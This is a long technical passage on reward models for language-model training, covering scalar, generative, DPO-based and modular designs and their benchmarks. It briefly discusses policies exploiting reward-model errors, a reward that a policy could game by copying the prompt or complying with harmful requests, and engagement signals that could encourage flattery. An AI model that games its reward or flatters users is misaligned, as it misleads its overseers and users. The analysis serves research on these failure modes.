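The Bradley–Terry loss does not set the scores' zero point, so developers often centre them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists subtracting a running mean as one method. Ziegler and colleagues also set the scale, adjusting the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers.

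The scale of a reward model's scores matters because it changes the relative weight of the KL penalty, whose coefficient is β. If one model's scores differ by 10 points where another's differ by 1, the same β gives a penalty only a tenth as strong relative to the reward. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the offset or scale of the scores, so adjusting either matters most for algorithms such as PPO.

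Llama 2 uses the strength of a preference to set a margin, while INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, uses it to weight the training pairs. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the language model GPT-4o labelled the size of each preference for INF-ORM, and pairs with a larger difference got more weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a margin on role-playing prompts. Adding it to the Bradley–Terry loss raised accuracy on pairs from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when general data was mixed in.

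Gains of this size don't always carry over. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models based on Gemma-2-27B and found that the original, trained with a plain Bradley–Terry loss, had a higher average score than every variant trained with a modified loss. They note that the comparison covers only one series of models.

### Better data or more data

Skywork-Reward-V2 also uses the plain loss. Its developers focused on the data, collecting 40 million preference pairs from public sources and cleaning them in two stages.

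The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Human annotators carefully labelled a small set, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run code. Language models labelled many more pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples. A reward model trained on the machine labels was then tested on the human ones, and the next round focused on pairs similar to those it got wrong.

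In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining pairs, and language models judged those where the label and the reward model disagreed. About 26 million pairs remained. Using a reward model to help choose the training data for its successor could preserve its blind spots. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a partial check.

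Cleaning the data mattered more than the amount of it. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the initial model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more cleaned data kept improving the results.

Human checking accounted for most of the gain in a test of a single round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while filtering by people added 2.3. Annotators improved the reward model by 3.2 points when they had guidelines and external tools, but by 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and two answers.

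Comparisons between older models also suggest that the amount of training data is a poor predictor of a reward model's quality. InternLM2-7B-Reward, trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, scored 53.4 on *RewardBench 2*, while an earlier Skywork model of similar size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 71.8 (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models*). The two started from different language models, so data can't explain the whole difference.

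### The strongest scalar models

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The table also gives Liu and colleagues' average over seven benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*.

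| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | *RewardBench 2* | Seven-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 80,000 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 80,000 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 26 million | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 26 million | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 8 billion | 26 million plus reversed pairs | 86.5 | 88.6 |

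For the last model, Liu and colleagues added back some of the 14 million pairs they had discarded, with winner and loser swapped. This helped, which suggests that many of the original labels were reversed.

More than a year later, Skywork-Reward-V2 still leads other scalar models in published comparisons. A table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) ranks its 40M version first on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, with an average of 96.0. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a modular system, which combines a language model's grades with automatic checks of explicit requirements, scored highest of the systems compared on *RewardBench 2*, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

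In 2025, scalar models still had a weakness on problems that need step-by-step reasoning. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions, the 40M version averaged 83.4%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 86.2% at its highest setting. The scalar model scored higher on knowledge (79.9% to 67.5%) but lower on coding (85.7% to 100%). It has to judge in a single pass, while a reasoning model can work through the program first. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* also found that plain scalar models tend to overfit and perform worse on unfamiliar datasets.

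### A distribution over ratings

A language model can also score an answer without a new layer. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* asks the model for a rating from 1 to 9 and reads the probabilities it assigns to those nine number tokens. After rescaling them to add up to 1, the system takes the average rating, weighted by probability, as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \cdot p(s|x,y)$$

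The training labels are still comparisons. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser. Suppose the model gives the winner, answer A, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and gives the loser, D, equal chances of a 3 and a 7. A's reward, its average rating, is 7.6, and D's is 5. A's rating is higher whenever A gets an 8, and half of the time when it gets a 7, so its chance of winning is 60% + 20% = 80%. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Both answers get a 7 in the remaining 20% of cases, and this tie counts as a failure in the loss.

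The model's distribution for D is split between poor and fairly good ratings, which the average of 5 doesn't show. The spread of the distribution can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. Taking only the most probable rating does 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points worse than averaging, mainly because many answers then tie.

The method can also give scores an absolute meaning, which Bradley–Terry training does not. If annotators label some answers as bad, normal or good, training can concentrate the model's probabilities for those answers on ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. In a model with 32 billion parameters, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. It had mixed effects on how well the model chose the better answer, perhaps because an AI system produced most of the quality labels for general data, with only simple human correction.

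Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the new loss helps, but only slightly. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 to 17 points higher than this larger model on the three benchmarks they share besides the original RewardBench. The smaller model was trained on 26 million pairs and the larger one on 130,000 examples, so the data probably matter more than the form of the output.

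Other designs keep a separate output layer but make it describe a distribution of possible rewards. Some predict a mean and a variance, which assumes the distribution has a single peak. The output layer in *Diffusion Reward Models* starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible reward, guided by the hidden state. Repeating this gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have several peaks, and the sample's mean is the score used for training.

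For tasks with checkable solutions, a model can also output numbers before the end of the text. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the solution will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. Both learn from labels on individual solutions, not from comparisons between answers.

### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

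Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward can nevertheless be calculated from the policy's probabilities. The reason lies in the KL penalty. If training maximises the average reward minus this penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

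The exponential makes answers with high rewards more probable than they were at the start, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become through training. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO puts the remaining log-ratios into the usual loss and adjusts the policy directly.

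Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised answer A's log-probability from −42 to −40 and lowered D's from −47 to −50. A's implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and D's is 0.1 × −3 = −0.3. The difference of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of beating D. The starting model's implicit reward is 0 for every answer, so the calculation needs both models.

These rewards did well at first. On the first leaderboard of the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, three of the top five entries were DPO-trained language models. The other two were Starling reward models, one of which later scored only 45.5 on *RewardBench 2*, according to *Diffusion Reward Models*. None of the 21 leading entries that Malik and colleagues list in 2025 is a DPO model, which could mean that DPO models fell behind or that few were entered. *RMGAP* (2026) still tests two DPO models.

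### What the hidden state holds

The scalar output layer reduces thousands of numbers to one, so very different hidden states can receive the same score. In the small example above, the original w gives a score of 1.0 to answer A's hidden state, (0.5, 1.0, −0.2), and would give the same score to (1.0, 0.0, 0.0). Only movement along w changes the score, so if a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, moving it in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w has no effect.

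Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use some of this discarded information. Their method compares the hidden states of all the answers in a group and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then moves the rewards of similar answers closer together:

$$\tilde r = (I + \lambda L)^{-1} r$$

Here r is the list of original rewards, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix L is the negative of the similarity between two answers, and each diagonal entry is the sum of one answer's similarities to the others.

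Suppose three answers have rewards of 3, 0 and −3. The first two have nearly the same hidden state, with a similarity of 1, and the third is unrelated to both. With λ = 1, the rewards become 2, 1 and −3. The GRPO advantages change from 1.22, 0 and −1.22 to 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The second answer now has a positive advantage because its hidden state is close to that of the first answer, which had a high reward.

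Li and colleagues tested this with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, which wrote eight answers per prompt. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, was 57.8%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary GRPO. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for answer length, it was 42.9%, compared with 36.3%. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed. All three benchmarks used language models as graders, so the results aren't direct evidence that people would prefer the answers.

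Judging by the controls, the hidden states probably contributed something. Pulling all rewards towards the group's mean and measuring similarity by the scores alone each had little effect. Using the policy's hidden states helped somewhat, and assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong answers made the results worse than with ordinary GRPO.

The benefit came mainly from groups whose rewards varied widely. In groups whose rewards varied little, the average reward fell slightly. The method assumes that answers with similar hidden states deserve similar rewards, which could be false when a correct solution and an incorrect one differ by a single digit.

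## Can a model that writes out its judgement supply the score?

Yes, but developers have to extract the score from the model's output. A generative reward model keeps the ordinary next-token layer of a language model. It reads a prompt with one or more answers, may write some reasoning, and ends with a verdict or a grade. The score can be the probability of the verdict, a grade in the text, or the mean of several grades. Most of these designs use comparisons or rankings as training labels, and some of the models also compare answers when scoring.

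### The probability of a verdict

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built a model called GenRM to check solutions to reasoning problems. It reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes":

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$$

The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction to output "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, so the labels reflect correctness, not human preference. In this form, computing the score takes only one pass over the text, as with a scalar reward model, and GenRM did about as well as scalar verifiers or slightly better.

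GenRM improved more when it wrote a step-by-step check, v, before its verdict, so that the score becomes p(Yes | x, y, v). In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount, and the solution charged $8 in total for both. The scalar verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999, while GenRM's average score across 32 separate checks was 0.0015.

On college mathematics questions, the language model that wrote the solutions got 47.6% right with a single attempt. When a verifier chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy rose to 53.0% with the scalar verifier and 56.1% with GenRM, though both had trained only on grade-school problems.

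### Why reasoning pushes the probability towards 0 or 1

Suppose a written check ends with "Step 3 is wrong, so the final answer is wrong." A "Yes" after that would contradict the text, so the model gives it a probability close to 0, even if the check itself is mistaken. The model may still be unsure about the solution, but the uncertainty now lies in which check it happens to write. Its overall chance of saying "Yes" is an average over all the checks it could write:

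$$p(\text{Yes}) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\,p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)\,\right]$$

For example, suppose 70% of a model's checks are favourable and give "Yes" a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% are unfavourable and give it a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of "Yes" is about 0.70, but a single check gives a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging 32 checks reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.45 to 0.08.

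Zhang and colleagues average over 32 checks because individual checks can contain errors, and their published examples fit this explanation. Two other wrong solutions had average scores of 0.2498 and 0.438, almost exactly 8/32 and 14/32, as one would expect if 8 and 14 checks had ended in a nearly certain "Yes" and the rest in a nearly certain "No". A few examples can't show how common this pattern is.

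The loss of gradation is a particular problem for GRPO. If four answers all get favourable checks and score 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.997, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 9, 5, 5 and 1 would give the same advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences that may come only from the wording of the checks can affect the policy as much as large ones.

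Another way to keep the score graded is to leave out the reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains generative verifiers without written rationales and uses their confidence as a graded reward. However, these verifiers compare an answer with a reference answer, which open-ended prompts often lack.

### Grades in the text

A developer can also ask the model to write a grade from 1 to 10, but having only ten possible values leads to many ties. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that grades one answer at a time, and found a tie rate of 8.2% across their benchmarks. Averaging two grades for each answer cut the rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47%.

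Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM around this kind of averaging. For each prompt, the model works in four steps:

1. It writes principles for judging answers to this particular prompt.
2. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number grade from 1 to 10.
4. It repeats the process several times with the answers in a different order, and the system adds up each answer's grades.

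Adding the grades ranks the answers in the same order as averaging them. With one sample there are 10 possible totals, and with 32 samples there are 289, from 32 to 320. Each sample can also apply different principles, so the total may reflect more aspects of quality. The paper calls this design pointwise because every answer gets its own grade. But the model reads all the answers together, so an answer's grade can depend on the others, and this report calls that listwise.

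Across four sets of tests, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% with one sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. A scalar model built from the same language model and compatible training data averaged 68.6%. On tasks with checkable solutions, the scalar model was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 66.7% compared with 60.4% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples.

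Simple addition gives poor critiques the same weight as good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second, scalar model to predict whether a critique had led to the right choice. Keeping only the better half of 32 samples raised the average to 72.8%. Removing the principles lowered the result without repeated sampling from 69.9% to 67.5%.

### Training on preference labels

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the reward model itself. The model reads two answers with a known preference between them and writes several judgements. A judgement earns a reward of +1 if it picks the preferred answer and −1 otherwise, and GRPO makes the correct judgements more likely. If six of eight judgements are right, each right one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final choice.

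*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applies this method to small models that already reason at length, which their developers had trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *RM-R1* (2025) adds a step before reinforcement learning, in which its models learn from examples of high-quality reasoning. Its models also sort tasks by type and write a rubric, or list of criteria, for the judgement. Removing the sorting, the reasoning examples or the reinforcement learning made the results worse.

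*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned prompts with and without checkable solutions into judgement tasks with a known correct verdict. Its models learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and recheck whether an answer was correct.

Song and colleagues collected published results for these models, all with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Answers read together | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
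|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model | 2 | 420,000 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 91.2 |
| RM-R1 | 2 | 73,000 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 90.9 |
| J1 | 2 | 22,000 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 |
| IRPM, one grade | 1 | 21,000 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 |
| IRPM, mean of eight grades | 1 | 21,000 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 |

The best version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, beat all of these on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so a model can be highly accurate without writing out a judgement. But Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on far more data. Song and colleagues trained a scalar model and a pairwise generative model from the same 32-billion-parameter language model on the same 21,000 pairs. The scalar model averaged 71.6% on the two benchmarks, and the generative model averaged 77.7%. Reasoning seems to help most when preference data are scarce.

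A pairwise model picks the better of two answers but doesn't score either one. Using it to train a policy requires another step, such as RRC's win counts or a tournament among the answers, which makes the whole system modular.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. Training that rewards only the verdict therefore also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a solution with a serious mistake rarely arrives at the correct number.

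In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique by comparing models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26.1% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 33.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 with 44.2%. The paper's summary gives a range of 20–30%, but two of these figures are higher.

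In one example, the prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly prefers answer A, but it calls both answers factually correct and praises A's structure. The human critic calls B historically inaccurate. A model that misses such errors could choose wrongly when the inaccurate answer is better organised.

The measurement is limited because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparing, even for its own critiques, and because a sound objection that the human critic hadn't thought of could count as a flaw. The best versions of this comparison were right on 45 or 46 of the 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand. Gemini was right on only 36 when it was asked whether a critique was sound without being shown the human one.

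As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the training reward when the verdict is correct and the critique makes the same main points as the human one. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for examples without them. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores in its table average 63.4%.) The model's critiques also used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

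Better critiques also seemed to help policy training. The researchers trained one policy with this reward model and another with a version that had learned from verdicts alone. In both cases, they used a tournament to turn pairwise verdicts into scores. According to four language-model judges, the first policy won 52% of comparisons with the second and lost 39%.

### A pointwise judge trained from pairs

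A model that grades answers one at a time can supply rewards without a tournament, but human grades for training it are expensive. Song and colleagues instead train such a model on ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the model writes four critiques of the winner and four of the loser, seeing only the answer it is critiquing, and ends each critique with a grade. In the version they recommend, a critique of the winner earns +1 if its grade is above the loser's average grade, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the loser earns +1 if its grade is below the winner's average.

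Suppose the winner's grades are 8, 7, 6 and 5, averaging 6.5, and the loser's are 7, 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5.5. The winner's first three critiques earn +1 and the fourth earns −1. Among the loser's critiques, only the first earns −1. GRPO then computes advantages separately for each group of four. When the labels record how strongly people preferred the winner, the method also requires a larger gap for stronger preferences.

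The researchers also tried the Bradley–Terry probability, σ(winner's grade − loser's grade), as the reward, and training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the gap between the two grades widens, even after they are in the right order, so the grades spread further apart. The ±1 reward stops increasing once a grade is on the right side of the average.

Writing a critique before the grade raised an 8-billion-parameter version's average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 71.6% to 74.0%. The grades also generally match the critiques, since the grades GPT-5 inferred from the critiques alone had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones. But a grade can match a critique that is wrong. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet rated 95.9% of a sample of critiques as factually correct. That figure may be too high, because language models did poorly at judging critiques without a human critique for comparison.

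### Reasoning that feeds a scalar output layer

Another design keeps the written reasoning but takes the score from a scalar output layer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* uses two copies of a language model. The first copy, called the generator, reads the prompt and all the answers, then writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer, and a grade for each. The second has a scalar output layer and reads everything the first has read and written. It computes each answer's score from the hidden state just before that answer's written grade.

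Rankings enter as training labels. The scalar model learns to make the labelled ranking more probable under the Plackett–Luce formula, and the generator's reward is the logarithm of that same probability. With z as the reasoning and ρ as the labelled ranking, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(\rho \mid x, z)\right]$$

Suppose the generator writes two evaluations of the same pair of answers. After reading the first, the scalar model scores the labelled winner 2 points higher, which gives the label a probability of 0.88 and a log probability of −0.13. After reading the second, it scores the answers equally, and the log probability is −0.69. Subtracting the average, −0.41, gives the first evaluation an advantage of 0.28 and the second an advantage of −0.28. Training then makes the generator more likely to write evaluations like the first, whether or not the grades written in them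 are right.

The experiments compared four models based on the same 4-billion-parameter language model. In the table, "separate goals" means that the generator's reward depended on its own written grades. Kendall's τ measures agreement with the labelled rankings on prompts like those in training. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The other two columns show accuracy on unfamiliar data. One of them, PPE Correctness, tests whether a model can recognise correct solutions.

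| Model | Kendall's τ | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning and scalar layer, separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning and scalar layer, shared goal | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the reasoning with a scalar layer. The shared goal adds only 1.1 and 0.2 points on the last two benchmarks, and each model had just one training run, so chance could explain those differences. But the scalar layer often ordered answers correctly when the written grades had them wrong, and it did so more often with the shared goal. This suggests that the reasoning contains useful information that the written grades lose.

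Repeated sampling may help less with this kind of design. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier model that writes a critique and then uses a scalar layer. Its scores barely changed even when its critiques did, so averaging eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM.

### Inferring the prompt from the answer

Small language models are poor judges, but they may still be able to guess what question an answer was responding to. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, use this ability in a method called FLIP. The model sees only the answer and writes the instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the overlap in words between the inferred instruction and the real prompt, measured by the F1 score:

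$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the real prompt} + \text{words in the inferred one}}$$

FLIP needs no training, preference labels, reference answers or rubrics. A model reads an answer and infers the prompt, and the answer's reward is based on how many words the inferred prompt shares with the real one. Suppose the real prompt is "Why does the sky appear blue?" and the model infers "Explain why the sky appears blue" from the correct answer, A. Each prompt has six words and they share four, so A's reward is 0.67. From answer C, "Because it is daytime", the model might infer "Why is it light outside?", which shares only "why" with the real prompt, so C's reward is 0.18.

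Answer D claims that the sky reflects the sea. From this, the model could easily infer "Why is the sky blue?", which has only five words and shares four of them with the prompt, so this false answer would earn 0.73, more than the correct one. FLIP mainly measures whether an answer addresses the prompt. A factual error lowers the reward only if it changes the inferred question, as when an answer names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States and the model infers a question about China.

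The results show the same limitation. On four parts of *RewardBench 2*, 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 34.5% with FLIP. Without it, they averaged 17.3% when grading answers singly, 19.7% when comparing pairs and 21.0% when ranking all four answers. Guessing would average 25%, so the paper's headline improvement of 79.6% is relative to scores below chance. FLIP scored 59.6% on the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, but only 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions.

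FLIP still gave a useful training signal. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 64.6% with FLIP, and to 63.5% when the same small model graded answers directly. FLIP doesn't suit prompts that a model should refuse, because an answer that complies with a harmful request makes the request easy to infer. A policy could also earn a high reward by copying the prompt into its answer.

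### The cost of writing a judgement

A generative model reads the prompt and answer in one forward pass, as a scalar model does, but then runs roughly one more pass for each token it writes. If the prompt and answer have 1,000 tokens and the critique has 500, the generative model processes 1,500 tokens, which takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the scalar model. The delay grows much more, because the 500 extra passes must run one after another.

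Averaging over 32 critiques brings the total to 17,000 tokens, or 17 times the scalar model's computation, even if the model reads the prompt and answer only once. The critiques can run in parallel if there is enough hardware. Critiques can be much longer than 500 tokens, and the limit was 8,192 in the experiments on latent reasoning. The design in those experiments also needs an extra pass through the scalar model after the generator has finished. FLIP needs less computation because it writes only a short instruction, and GenRM without reasoning needs about as much as a scalar model.

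Song and colleagues timed the reward models during policy training. IRPM took 210 seconds per training step, and RM-R1, which compares pairs, took 560. A scalar model was faster than both. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours in the policy training that followed.

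## What are the parts of a modular reward system?

A modular reward system has up to five parts. The policy supplies a set of answers, and a judge compares or grades them. An aggregator turns the judge's verdicts into a ranking or a tally, a normaliser sets the scale, and a combiner adds other signals, such as a penalty for bad formatting. Hugging Face gave ranking as only one example of a modular design, and several well-known modular systems never rank answers at scoring time.

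### What passes between the parts

| Part | Takes in | Passes on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A prompt | A set of answers | All the answers are alike |
| Judge | The prompt and one or more answers | Verdicts or grades | It favours whichever answer comes first |
| Aggregator | Verdicts or grades | An order, a tally or an average | Bad verdicts count as much as good ones |
| Normaliser | The tally | Rewards on a fixed scale | Trivial differences become large |
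| Combiner | Rewards from several sources | One number | One source drowns out the rest |

In the blue-sky example, answers A, B, C and D had 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. One possible normaliser spaces them evenly between 1 and −1, which gives 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. If the combiner then subtracts 0.5 from B for exceeding a length limit, B's reward falls to −0.17, which is still above C's.

Developers can replace one part of a modular system and keep the others. They can make the length penalty stricter by changing one number, whereas a scalar reward model would need new training data. They can also check the judge's verdicts against human labels before using them to train the policy. If a scalar model gives a response a low score, developers can't tell from the number alone whether the cause was the response's length or its content.

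Each additional part can also introduce errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a pointwise system in which a program extracts the judge's grade from its text. If the program finds no valid grade, it substitutes a 5. Suppose three answers get grades of 8, 8 and 7, and the judge does not format its grade for the fourth correctly. The fourth answer receives a 5 and a GRPO advantage of −1.63, so training makes it less probable even if it was the best of the four.

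### Judging two answers together

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both answers as one text. Its transformer can relate any word in one answer to any word in the other, so it can detect a single step where two explanations differ. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, so its scores have to be precise enough to reflect that difference.

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued that comparing answers directly is most useful when they are close in quality. Their judge, PairRanker, has only 400 million parameters. It scores each answer in a pair, and the difference between the scores is its confidence that the first answer is better. They also released a reward model of this design, called PairRM.

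The training data came from 11 language models, which each answered the same 100,000 prompts. Answers to the same prompt were paired, and the winner was the one that an automatic measure, rather than a person, rated closer to a reference answer. Each prompt's 11 answers form 55 pairs, but five random pairs per prompt were enough for training.

The researchers then used PairRanker to choose one of the 11 answers to each test prompt. Its choices had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.50 for the best pointwise method and 3.90 for always using the best single language model. ChatGPT ranked the answers by comparing every pair, because large-scale human evaluation was too expensive. The experiment did not test how well PairRanker trains a policy.

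### Why the order of the answers matters

Language models use the position of each token, so swapping two answers can change which one ranks higher. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to make PairRanker more consistent. At scoring time they also ran it on every pair in both orders, which takes 110 passes for 11 answers.

Some algebra shows how the second pass helps. Suppose the judge would favour answer i by d if order had no effect, but adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. Its confidence in i is d + b when i comes first, and its confidence in j is −d + b when j comes first. Subtracting the second from the first removes the bonus:

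$$s_{ij} - s_{ji} = (d + b) - (-d + b) = 2d$$

With d = 0.75 and b = 1.25, the judge favours i by 2.0 in one order and j by 0.5 in the other, so i wins by 1.5 overall. The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same in both orders. If the judge gives a long first answer a larger bonus than a short one, some of the bias remains.

PairRanker's default aggregator, MaxLogits, adds up these differences over all of an answer's opponents. A simpler aggregator, MaxWins, counts wins and did worse in Jiang and colleagues' tests, probably because it discards the judge's confidence.

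Many generative judges give only a verdict, with no measure of confidence. If such a judge picks the first answer in both orders, the system can record a tie and give each answer half a win. In the example above, this would keep j from getting a full win because of its position, but it would also hide the judge's underlying preference for i.

### Pointwise and pairwise models at Meta

Meta uses both a pointwise and a pairwise reward model to develop the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, and both reward models are trained on these choices. The two answers appear in random order in the training data so that the pairwise model can't learn to rely on position.

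Only the pointwise model guides reinforcement learning. When a new version of the policy is ready, both reward models estimate how often its answers beat the previous version's. The pairwise model serves as a check in case the policy has learned to exploit errors in the pointwise model. This check is only partly independent, because both reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same preference data.

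In one experiment, three annotators labelled each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, the pairwise model was right 72.1–72.9% of the time, depending on its training labels, and the pointwise model 70.6–71.0%. Both scored about 67% without this training. Reading the answers together improved accuracy by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

High win rates can be misleading. For the twelfth version, the win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, while the rate on internal traffic fell to 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a warning of overfitting. Even a reliable win rate would measure how engaging the characters are, which isn't the same as how good they are for users.

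Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. It uses these predictions only to help select answers for fine-tuning. A combiner could also add them to the reward, but that could encourage flattery and discourage useful questions, because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skip it after a clarifying question.

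Scores from the pointwise model were also hard to compare across prompts, as expected from Bradley–Terry training. Long conversations got systematically lower scores. When the team looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, role-playing and romantic conversations were over-represented fourfold. The team now looks for prompts whose answers vary widely in score, which only requires comparing scores within each prompt.

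Testing one part at a time can also show that a fault lies elsewhere. When the researchers removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, the average number in the policy's answers still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Developers often blame the reward model when a policy overuses emojis, but this policy was imitating earlier turns in the conversations, so the training prompts needed cleaning too.

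### Separate models for preferences and rules

Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, had separate reward models for preferences and rules, and neither ranked answers when scoring them. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the preference models each output a single number and were trained on people's choices among several answers. The rule model read a conversation and one rule, such as a ban on financial advice, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed the rule. Many of its labels came from people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule and then reported whether they had succeeded.

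For reinforcement learning, Sparrow's developers added the parts together:

$$R = \tilde R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde R_{\text{rule},i} - \beta T - \gamma F$$

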